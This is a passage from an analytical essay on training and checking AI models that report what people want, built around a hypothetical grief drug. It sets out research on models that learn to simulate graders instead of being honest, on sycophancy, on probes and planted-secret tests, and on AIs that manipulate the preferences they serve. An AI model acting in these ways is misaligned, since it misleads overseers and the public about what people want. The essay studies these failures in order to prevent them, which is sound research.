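Studies of contested moral questions offer similar evidence. In a 2026 study of who should receive a kidney, which Hosseini and colleagues also cite, models didn't reproduce the indecision people express about hard choices. In other experiments, models that had to divide resources fairly tended to maximise the total benefit, while people cared more about spreading it equally. Rewording the instructions made little difference. If models fill gaps in people's values this consistently, their answers will all lean the same way. Such a model might respond to a question about the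 grief drug by adding up the suffering the drug would prevent and reporting that people want it, even though many had asked for more time to think.

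## Training a model to report unsettled wants, and checking the result

If models tend to fill the gaps in people's preferences, developers will have to train them not to. Developers usually train a model by grading its answers, so the grader needs some way to tell which answers are right. The grader can check a forecast of rain for Tuesday against that day's weather, but no later event will confirm a model's report that nothing settles whether a widower wants the grief drug he has been offered. He might say yes the next day, but that wouldn't show whether he had a settled view when the model made its report.

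Friedl and colleagues define honesty as giving one's best guess. In the same paper, they prove that correct grading doesn't guarantee an honest model, even when graders know every right answer.

### Why correct feedback isn't enough

The proof uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows between points show what affects what. The points stand for facts about the world, the AI's decisions, and the reward it gets in training. An arrow into a decision means that the AI has the information from the arrow's starting point when it decides.

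In the paper's main example, an AI answers questions about the weather using a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Those measurements are observable. Sunshine affects them but isn't in the report, so it is latent, and the AI has to infer it. A variable can be latent for one person and observable for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Developers can't directly reward an AI for being right about something latent for them. If they have no record of the sunshine, the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward.

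Suppose the wind gauge jams after training and always shows no wind. An AI that aims to describe the weather correctly would stop relying on the gauge once it learned of the fault, but one that aims to repeat the report would go on answering "no wind". Both would have given the same answers and earned the same rewards while the gauge worked. Friedl and colleagues call an AI robustly capable if it pursues its goal as well as possible under any such change. A robustly capable AI may still have a goal its developers didn't intend.

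The next step is to add an evaluator to the diagram. Let Y be the truth, E the evaluator's best guess about it and D the AI's answer. The reward is

U = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

An AI could earn this reward honestly, by answering with its own best guess about Y, or as a human simulator, by predicting E. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, Y and E always agree there, so both kinds of AI earn full reward. If the evaluator would be wrong in at least one situation that training didn't cover, the two AIs would give different answers there, but the developers can't tell from the rewards which kind they have. Unless something else in the training method favors one, it may produce either.

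For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or faulty without error. An AI trained on these labels could learn to find faults, or to predict which faults the engineer would notice. The two methods would give different answers only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. Copying the mistakes then gets more reward than answering correctly, and Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable AI will be a simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an AI that can't predict them may still do best by telling the truth.

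The theorem about perfect feedback shows that training may produce a simulator, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Training may find honest models more easily than simulators, but developers would need evidence of this, and a record of correct answers can't provide it. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that the AI's answer doesn't change the facts it describes, but a published report on public opinion may change that opinion.

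A developer could train a model on thousands of questions about clean water, safe streets and other things that people plainly want. The model might learn what people want, or it might learn what graders think people want. It would score perfectly on these questions either way, but its answer about the grief drug, on which people have no settled view, could depend on which it had learned.

### When the question has no value to report

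The proof assumes that every question refers to a variable that has a value. "Was the sun shining?" meets this assumption, but "Do people want the drug offered?" may not, because "want" has several possible meanings. Developers can fix that by asking a more exact question that a survey can answer, such as whether most people would say yes to two particular wordings.

The widower is a harder case, because even an exact question about what he would want after reflection may have no yes-or-no answer. Allowing "not settled" as a third value brings the question back within the definition of honesty. But the theorem then applies again, and graders have to know which of the three values is correct. There is no instrument for detecting that nothing settles what a man wants, whereas a better instrument might one day record the sunshine, as Galle's telescope revealed Neptune. Graders could reliably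 mark "not settled" only in cases they already understood, which would probably be the easiest.

Friedl and colleagues mention that a question can also be read as asking whether the model believes any answer to it. A model could then honestly reply that it doesn't. But it might give that reply either because it lacks information about the widower or because there is nothing more to find out.

A developer could get correct labels by inventing people. For example, the developer could describe a widower whose judgements limit the weight he gives to relief to between 0.3 and 0.7, and add nothing else. There are no facts about a fictional person beyond what his story gives or implies, so "not settled" is the correct label. A program could generate thousands of such people. But a model trained on them might learn to say "not settled" whenever a short description lacks a number. A real widower could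 talk for three hours without obviously leaving anything out, so success with invented people wouldn't show that the model could recognise the gap in his values.

### Rewarding a model for saying "not settled"

Suppose a grader has a yes or no label for every question. The model gains 1 point for matching the label, loses c points for missing it and gets 0 for saying "not settled". If its preferred answer has a probability p of matching, it can expect to score

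p − c(1 − p)

Answering pays when this is above zero, which means

p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of matching the label, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. A penalty of 1 has no effect on a yes-or-no question, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50 per cent.

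Even a large penalty may not make the model admit that a want is unsettled, because p is the probability of matching the label, and the label can be easy to predict even when people have no settled view. In the earlier invented survey, 64 per cent of people said yes when the ministry described the drug as "ending prolonged suffering". Suppose 101 randomly chosen annotators, the people who supply the labels, see only this wording and have to say yes or no. The majority will say yes about 998 times in 1,000, so the model gains by answering unless the penalty is several hundred points. With 1,001 annotators, no penalty a developer would plausibly use is large enough.

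In the same survey, 40 per cent of people changed their answer when the description changed. A model trained on these labels would predict yes with near certainty even though no stable majority says yes, and the grader would mark the prediction correct. Some of the labels might not reflect a preference at all, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with human ratings of AI replies.

A high penalty can also make the model say "not settled" when that is false. Suppose every nurse in the country has a firm view of the drug, but the model is only 60 per cent sure which side has the majority. With a penalty of 3, its best move is to say the matter isn't settled. The ministry would conclude that nurses were undecided, when the model just didn't know enough about them.

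To prevent this, "not settled" has to be an answer that can be wrong, and "I don't know" has to be a separate reply. The labels also need "not settled" as a third category.

| Model's reply | Label is "yes" | Label is "no" | Label is "not settled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | −c | −c |
| No | −c | +1 | −c |
| Not settled | −c | −c | +1 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier model gave a 70 per cent probability that nothing settles what the widower wants. With a penalty of 2, the answer "not settled" has an expected score of 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1, so the model should give that answer. With a penalty of 3, the expected score falls to −0.2, so the model should answer "I don't know", although its beliefs are the same. Developers could avoid this sudden switch by asking for all three probabilities and scoring those instead.

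To get labels for real populations, developers could ask the same people a question in several wordings, some weeks apart, and use the label "yes" or "no" only if most of them give that answer every time. In the invented survey, neither answer had such a majority, so the label would be "not settled".

These labels are worth paying for, but they show only that neither side has a stable majority. Some people may have switched answers because they wrongly thought the drug erases memories, and a short explanation might give them a settled view. The labels also depend on which wordings the developers consider fair.

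### Telling people what they want to hear

Graders may also prefer reports that agree with them. If graders who support the grief drug give higher marks to reports saying the public supports it, a capable model can improve its score by working out what each grader thinks. The predictable mistakes the theorem describes can therefore lead to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

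Sycophancy in general is well documented. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that five AI assistants were sycophantic across several kinds of task, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. None of this research tested how models report what people want, but a model that tells users they are right could easily tell them that the public agrees.

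When wants are unsettled, a model can be sycophantic without saying anything false. It could tell the drug's manufacturer that 64 per cent of people want the drug offered to end prolonged suffering, and tell the hospice chaplain that only 38 per cent want it offered so that people no longer miss the dead. Both figures come from the same hypothetical survey, so someone who checked only one of the conversations would find an accurate statistic.

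A developer could detect this by putting the same question to the model many times and changing only what the user says about themselves. If the model's average estimate of public support for a policy is 61 per cent when the user supports it and 43 per cent when the user opposes it, the 18-point gap comes from who is asking. Some differences would be reasonable, since the manufacturer might want figures by region and the chaplain by religion, but the overall figure should be the same. The test would not detect a model that always leans towards its developer's opinion, because that would shift both averages equally.

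The ministry could also have the model write its report before anyone asks for it, with no information about the reader, and give everyone the same text. The model then can't tailor the report to an individual reader, though it may still have picked up its graders' opinions.

### Checking without an answer key

Many claims in a want report are forecasts of what people would say, so the ministry can check some of them by asking people. To reward accurate probabilities, it could use a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it really believes. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty of

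(f − x)²

where f is the forecast probability that something will happen and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model believes there is a 70 per cent chance that most people will say yes. Its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 70 per cent, 0.25 if it reports 50 per cent and 0.30 if it claims to be certain.

The ministry should ask the model for more than the total in favour, such as how many people will say yes to both wordings, no to both, or yes to only one. A model that treats a favourable poll as a settled view would underestimate how many people switch answers between wordings, and a survey would show the error. The ministry can't survey people about everything, but it could collect the model's forecasts on 200 questions and then pick 20 at random to test. Picking them afterwards would give the model no incentive to forecast some questions more carefully than others.

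Friedl and colleagues point out that scoring rules encourage honesty when a forecaster will receive the score, whereas developers want a model that is honest even when nobody will check. The model can probably tell that no survey will reveal what the widower would want after ten years of reflection, so good scores on next month's polls are only indirect evidence that it is honest about him.

The ministry can run a cheaper check, without a survey, by testing whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. If the model estimates that 64 per cent would say yes to one wording and 38 per cent to the other, the share who would say yes to both has to be between 2 and 38 per cent. If it gives 45 per cent for that share in another conversation, at least one of its figures is wrong. A program could run thousands of such checks overnight. But consistency is poor evidence of honesty, because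 a model that simulates an evaluator with firm opinions will be consistent too.

Asking people the same questions twice, in different words, is a better test of the model's reports of unsettled views. Suppose the model's estimate is that 40 per cent of people change their answer with the wording, but only 22 per cent of a random sample of 300 do. The margin of error is about five points, so the estimate greatly overstates how unsettled people are. The survey should include a question on which almost everyone has a firm view, such as whether tap water should be safe to drink. If 4 per cent of people change their answer to that question, a similar percentage may be changing their answer about the grief drug through carelessness.

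This would also catch a model that has learned to say "not settled" whenever a subject sounds controversial. If 96 per cent of people oppose secret treatment however the question is worded, it would be wrong for the model to call the public undecided.

None of these checks can distinguish an honest model from a simulator that gives the same answers. The two might differ internally, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, to provide feedback. Researchers could record a model's internal activity as it reads statements that the researchers know to be true or false, then train a small program called a probe to distinguish the two. If the model tells the ministry that most people want the drug offered, but the probe classifies its activity as typical of false statements, the ministry has a reason to doubt the report.

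The probe also has a problem with its answer key. Researchers believe all the true statements they train it on, so it might detect what people would believe instead of what the model believes. If they train it only on true and false statements, it has no category for claims that nothing settles. A model might also represent how each person would answer each wording of a question without representing whether that person has a settled view.

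Developers can test such methods on a model with a planted secret. They could teach it that 40 per cent of people change their answer about an invented product, train it to tell users that the public firmly wants the product, and ask another team to recover the true figure. Friedl and colleagues call for tests of this kind. Success would show that the team's method can find a planted fact, but beliefs that form during ordinary training could be harder to find.

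### What developers tell their models

Developers also write instructions for how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. In the October 2025 version of its instructions, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to look beyond the literal wording of a request to the intention behind it. If the intention is unclear, the model should give an answer that works on several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want.

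That is sensible when a user asks for help booking a hotel. But a report about the widower shouldn't fill the gap in his values with an average person's preference, because he may not have that preference.

On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should by default describe the context and the different views without taking a side. It should answer directly when there is no real dispute, such as over whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. A model could likewise state plainly that people oppose secret treatment and describe the disagreement about sales.

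The guidance distinguishes factual questions, matters of personal preference and moral questions, but "Do people want euthanasia to be legal?" doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories. A model that treats the question as factual may look up a poll and report the majority view. One that treats it as moral may explain the arguments on each side and never say how many people accept them. Under the guidance, models should also give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, which is difficult when acceptance depends on how the poll is worded.

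The rule against lying is more directly useful. OpenAI counts it as lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. Telling the manufacturer about the 64 per cent and keeping quiet about the 38 would break that rule. However, a business that builds a product on the model can override the rule with an explicit instruction, and can also have the model argue for one side. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that users may not know about the instruction. A drug company might set up a public information service in the same way, although some kinds of deception violate OpenAI's usage policies.

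OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, ranked the possible results when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. "Nothing settles this" has no obvious place in that ranking. A grader who understood the case would treat it as a confident right answer, but one who assumed there must be a yes or no would treat it as no answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of the February 2025 version by the blogger thezvi, lists the instruction to express uncertainty as a guideline. A model may set guidelines aside because of the context, and a minister's form with only two boxes might seem like a reason to do so.

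OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The guidance on premises could matter if a minister asked, "Since people want this drug, how soon can we sell it?"

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. The company's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the aim of good judgement "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". In the full document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to be open about how confident it is and to avoid deliberate vagueness and flattery. Answering only "it depends" would be hard to reconcile with these requests if Claude knew what the answer depended on. Askell and colleagues also allow that ethics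 may be indeterminate, and don't try to settle whether it is.

Both companies distinguish what users ask for from what would be good for them. OpenAI lets a model object politely if a request seems to go against the user's interests, but leaves the final decision to the user. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider whether users would approve, on reflection, of how much they rely on it. These instructions work best when the person concerned is in the conversation and can correct the model, but when the ministry asks about millions of absent people, nobody in the conversation can speak for them.

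Developers could require want reports to include details that graders can check for without knowing whether the want is settled. A report should give the wording behind each figure, include the most and least favourable results, and state whether the same people answered more than once. A report that nothing settles a person's preference should also include the two opposing weightings which that claim requires. A model could include all of this and still make up the figures, so someone would have to compare a random sample of reports with real surveys.

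## Leaving the question to later people, and how the report affects them

All these checks assume that the model has to answer. Christiano and colleagues propose asking an AI system only questions that people already understand, and leaving harder ones, such as how good a strange future would be, to people who have had longer to think.

### Questions with unambiguous answers

Christiano and colleagues call this "narrow" elicitation. A question qualifies if it already means something to the person asking and its right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. "Is the diamond still in the vault?" normally qualifies, but "Would a world without grief be a good one?" doesn't.

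They illustrate the boundary with a strawberry. Suppose someone asks an AI system to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, so there may be no right answer to whether the result is one. But the person can also ask why it looks like one. An ordinary strawberry looks that way because it grew on a plant descended from earlier plants, going back to one that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI assembled the fruit itself, it would be plainly wrong to give that history. It could instead say that something happened which the person wouldn't understand.

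Miasma, the bad air that some people blame for flu, is too crude a concept for most questions, so Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer about it as a failure of their method.

The public's idea of love is similarly crude when applied to the grief drug. A health ministry following this rule could show a widow a predicted video of herself looking content in ten years' time and let her ask why, instead of asking whether she will still love her husband if she takes the drug. She could ask whether she chose the drug, whether she could have refused it, and whether the woman in the video is describing her own life or reading a script from the manufacturer. These questions have definite answers even if "love" has no definite meaning.

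Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that such questions are enough to use powerful AI safely. They argue that if it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so an AI can avoid those futures without judging them. The grief drug doesn't fit this argument well, because the uncertainty comes from a safe medicine that people choose to take.

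An AI may give a wrong answer even to a clear question. *Is ELK enough?*, a post based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes cases where the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains enough information to work it out. Some reasonable designs would still answer "yes" wherever the diamond was, even with a reporter that faithfully translated the system's predictions.

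### A chain of delegates

Someone eventually has to decide about the drug. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way for that decision to guide what an AI does now.

Suppose the widow uses such an AI. She starts with the next 24 hours, which she can judge. The AI is considering many possible actions, each leading to a different tomorrow with a different version of her in it. She asks narrow questions about these versions and learns, for example, that one has eaten and another has missed a meal. Then she picks the person she would most trust to make the next choice, normally one of these versions of herself. If she is about to die, or thinks her daughter would choose more wisely, she can pick her daughter instead.

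The person she picks is H₁. H₁ then picks H₂ in the same way, H₂ picks H₃, and so on. These people don't exist yet, so the AI has to predict their choices. After many steps, the chain should reach someone who understands things that nobody understands today. The AI then predicts which action's results this last delegate would like best and picks that action, so the widow never has to say whether a world without grief would be good.

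The delegates judge possible worlds other than their own. If they judged only the world they lived in, the AI could get a good verdict by making them easy to please. Persuading the widow to be content doesn't improve the verdict on her world, because a delegate from a different possible world gives that verdict.

Christiano and colleagues leave several problems open. The AI can't be certain what will happen tomorrow, so each person chooses between sets of possible delegates, who may disagree. The AI also has to predict what people would say in situations that never occur, and it isn't clear that it could.

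### Whether people can afford to wait

The scheme assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources and keeps options open. It also assumes that people will accept a long wait, during which AI systems look after basic needs according to today's moral views, and that both the people and the AI can do basic reasoning about the situation. The AI doesn't need to know in detail what distant people will want, because it can protect them and let them decide later.

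Keeping options open favours delaying the grief drug, because Parliament can lift a ban later but the drug's effects are permanent. Selling it now would also change who makes the later decision, since in fifty years many of the delegates might never have grieved. But a woman widowed at 81 may die before that decision is made. A long trial with a few hundred volunteers might be a reasonable compromise, since it would show what life without grief is like while leaving almost everyone able to grieve.

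Errors could also build up along the chain. Suppose each daily choice has a one in 1,000 chance of leading somewhere bad, and no later delegate ever corrects it. The chance that the chain is still sound after a year is

0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69

After ten years, it is less than 3 per cent.

Christiano and colleagues answer that ordinary life carries the same risk. People make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade". They can be as cautious with an AI's help as without it. And if people's future selves can't work out what is good, even with better tools and many generations to try, there isn't much hope of a solution anyway.

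This is a fair reply about mistakes the widow would make without the AI, but a weaker one about mistakes that the AI's search makes more likely. Normally, nobody looks through thousands of possible tomorrows for the one she will approve of most readily, and such a search could favour those where her judgement is poor. Asking her only simple questions about meals and safety reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

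In later online discussions, Paul Christiano admitted that the process was somewhat frightening, though not really worse than how people manage now. He also agreed with a critic that asking future people whether things are going well would reward an AI for manipulating them, so the steps have to stay short. For example, someone in 2029 can judge 2030 if someone in 2028 has already judged that 2029 is going well.

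Another critic objected that there is no single state of knowing all the facts, because people can learn the same facts in different ways and reach different judgements. ARC replied that an answer is probably acceptable if a person could defensibly agree with it after some way of revealing the facts. That standard rules out clear errors, but it doesn't help with the man whose view of the grief drug depended on which argument he heard first, because both of his answers would pass.

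### Two announcements that both come true

The ministry may not be willing to wait. If it now publishes a report on what people want, people without a settled view may form one by reading it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that many people are undecided and take their lead from others. If the ministry announces that most people want the drug offered, 65 per cent come to want it. If it announces that most people don't, only 35 per cent do. Either announcement would come true if made, and the model would believe whichever one the ministry made, so it can't use accuracy or honesty to choose which to recommend.

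Social scientists were already studying public predictions of this kind in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a published forecast can be correct when people react to it. Let f(a) be the percentage of people who want the drug offered after the ministry publishes the figure a. The published figure is accurate if

f(a) = a

They showed that at least one such figure exists if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the published figure never causes a sudden jump in the response. On a graph, the curve for f starts on or above the diagonal line f(a) = a, because support can't be less than zero, and ends on or below it, because support can't be more than 100 per cent. So the curve must touch or cross the line somewhere.

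Public forecasts need not defeat themselves. Suppose people react against the majority, so that publishing a forecast of 60 per cent support lowers support to 50 per cent, and publishing a forecast of 50 per cent raises it to 60. If support changes evenly between those two forecasts, a forecast of 55 per cent comes true.

But there can be several accurate figures, because the published figure can affect support. Suppose support is 35 per cent after any published figure up to 40 per cent, rises steadily to 65 per cent as the published figure goes from 40 to 60 per cent, and stays there for anything higher. Published figures of 35, 50 and 65 per cent would then each be accurate.

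| Published figure | Support afterwards |
|---|---|
| 35% | 35% |
| 48% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 53% |
| 65% | 65% |

The accurate figures are 35, 50 and 65 per cent, but 50 is unstable. If the ministry publishes 52 and then keeps polling and publishing each new result, the figure rises through 53, 54.5 and 56.75 to about 60, and then to 65. If the ministry starts by publishing 48, the figure falls to 35. Two honest polls of 1,000 people could easily give 52 and 48 on the same day, so chance could determine what the country comes to want.

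Rewarding the model for accurate forecasts could make this worse. The Brier score encourages honesty when the forecast doesn't affect the result. Here, if the ministry publishes 50 per cent, it may be impossible to predict whether the next poll will find a majority, so the best expected penalty is 0.25. Publishing 65 or 35 makes the result nearly certain and the penalty close to zero. A model that chose the published figure would therefore score better by pushing people towards one side. The ministry can avoid this by sealing any forecast it scores until after the poll.

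The model can also report the effect of the announcement: "If you announce a majority, 65 per cent of people will want the drug offered. If you announce a minority, 35 per cent will." This is true whatever the minister does next, and it shows that the minister is choosing the result. It also tells an unscrupulous minister how to get the result they want, which is a good reason to publish the warning too.

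### An AI that changes the preferences it serves

An AI system that acts on people's preferences for years has many more chances to change them than a report, which affects opinion once. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such systems by making a person's reward function depend on a state of mind, θ, that the AI's actions can alter.

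In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now score the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them breaks even after two steps and gains from the third onwards, so it will convert him, even though he would have objected at the start. They argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have a similar incentive.

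The obvious remedy, using only Bob's original preferences, can cause what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns what he wants, the AI will keep him that way and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Serving a person's original preferences can even leave him unhappy with the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only that ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

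Suppose an AI helps the ministry over many years and tries to maximise public satisfaction with the ministry's policy on the grief drug. If the AI measures satisfaction by the views people hold at each moment, it has a reason to persuade them to like whatever the policy is. If it uses only today's views, it may discourage a change of mind that people would have welcomed.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. One of their own proposals allows an AI to influence people only if it passes this test:

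EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here π is what the AI does, π_noop is doing nothing, and EU_θ is how good the person in state of mind θ expects the results to be. The person must judge the AI's action at least as good as doing nothing in every state of mind they could come to have. Correcting the man who thinks the grief drug erases memories might well pass this test. Announcing a majority to create one wouldn't, because the people who would have opposed the drug after the other announcement would object. The test may be too strict to be useful, because in some cases only doing nothing passes.

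Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definitive standard exists for people whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without one.

### How much AI changes opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence of how far AI can shift people's views. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first two, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

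The AI systems raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could earn cash bonuses. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, which is a concern when the issue is a drug that is new to everyone.

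The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

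When 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when an AI persuaded them than when professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

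A view that fades within a year was probably never settled, so a poll taken straight after a conversation with an AI could measure a temporary reaction instead of a lasting preference. The government could later reverse most policies it based on such a poll. But someone who takes the grief drug because of a persuasive conversation will live with the result long after the conversation has stopped affecting their opinions.

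The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, whereas the ministry would want its model to inform. A few lines of statistics would presumably change fewer minds than a conversation. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views. If the ministry let the public question its model, a chat meant only to explain the poll might also shift their views.

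### Averaging over later selves

Christiano and colleagues consider a more worrying case, in which nobody can recognise the influence even afterwards. Suppose you watch a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them. You look back at your reasoning and can't find anything wrong with it.

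Their proposed safeguard relies on the many other adverts you could have watched. Beforehand, you wouldn't have cared which one you saw, so you would have found all your possible later selves equally acceptable. Almost all of them would think filling the world with paperclips was a bad idea. If the AI averages over those later selves, the one who saw the marketer's advert counts for very little. Nobody has to work out how the advert changed your mind, or even recognise it as manipulation.

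Suppose the grief drug's manufacturer can show the widow any one of 200 short films, and she has no preference among them. Suppose also that 190 would leave her opposed to the drug five years later and ten would leave her in favour. The manufacturer picks one of the ten. An AI that considers only her view after seeing that film will report that she supports the drug, while one that averages over all 200 will report that she would probably have opposed it.

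Averaging is much less useful if her later selves are evenly divided. If 100 films led her to one view and 100 led her to the other, her view would depend on which film she saw. That is worth reporting, but it doesn't settle what she wants. The average can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine a case where most changes to the air people breathe would slowly drive them mad. The sane person breathing ordinary air would then look like the exception, so the AI would need to know to give extra weight to familiar conditions.

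Wei Dai, a longtime participant in discussions of AI alignment, asked Christiano what would happen if many AIs agreed to promote the same goal, so that most of the adverts pushed people in the same direction. Dai had partly misunderstood Christiano, who meant the various adverts that one AI considered before choosing the most effective. But Christiano thought that several manipulators might well want the same thing. If two companies both sold the grief drug, changing only one company's film might make no difference, because the other's would still persuade the widow. Christiano hopes to vary all their decisions together, which is harder than varying one.

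Dai also asked why the method wouldn't filter out a friend's good arguments along with the bad ones. Christiano accepted that it would filter out anything that greatly changed a person's values unless the person specifically wanted that influence. The widow could say in advance that she wanted to hear from other bereaved people, and the AI would then treat their influence as welcome. But if she couldn't tell whether a friend was helping or manipulating her, she couldn't use the method to find out. She could think alone until she was wise enough to judge, or talk only to people she already trusted.

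### Asking first and giving reasons on several sides

The ministry can't yet average over the widow's possible lives, but it can use simpler safeguards. It could survey people before the model reports anything, then publish the results with the date and question wording. This would record what people said before the report could influence them. If support later rises from 48 to 65 per cent, nobody can claim that the report merely found a majority that already existed.

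Asking first doesn't protect people who read the report afterwards. The model can give them the main reasons on several sides, so that undecided readers have more to go on than the size of the majority. These reasons may still change people's minds, but readers can examine and reject a reason more easily than the news that most people disagree with them.

A balanced report needs a similar number of claims on each side, because the number of claims strongly predicts persuasion. A report with twelve points in favour of the drug and three against could mislead even if every point were true. A page with a few checked claims on each side would be safer than a chatbot that can produce dozens in a few minutes. Labelling the text as AI-generated is worth doing, but it probably won't make the text less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels made no difference.

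The two safeguards work best together, because asking first measures opinion before the report can affect it, and balanced reasons reduce the risk that the report pushes opinion in one direction. The ministry can also measure the remaining influence, which Carroll and colleagues define as a difference from how people's views would have developed without the AI. A randomised trial can estimate that difference. Before publishing the report, the ministry could choose 2,000 people at random, show it to a randomly selected half, and survey everyone. If 58 per cent of the readers want the drug offered and 52 per cent of the others do, the report has raised support by about six points, with a margin of error of about four. The ministry could then rewrite the report and test it again, and use the 52 per cent as its estimate of what people wanted before they read it.
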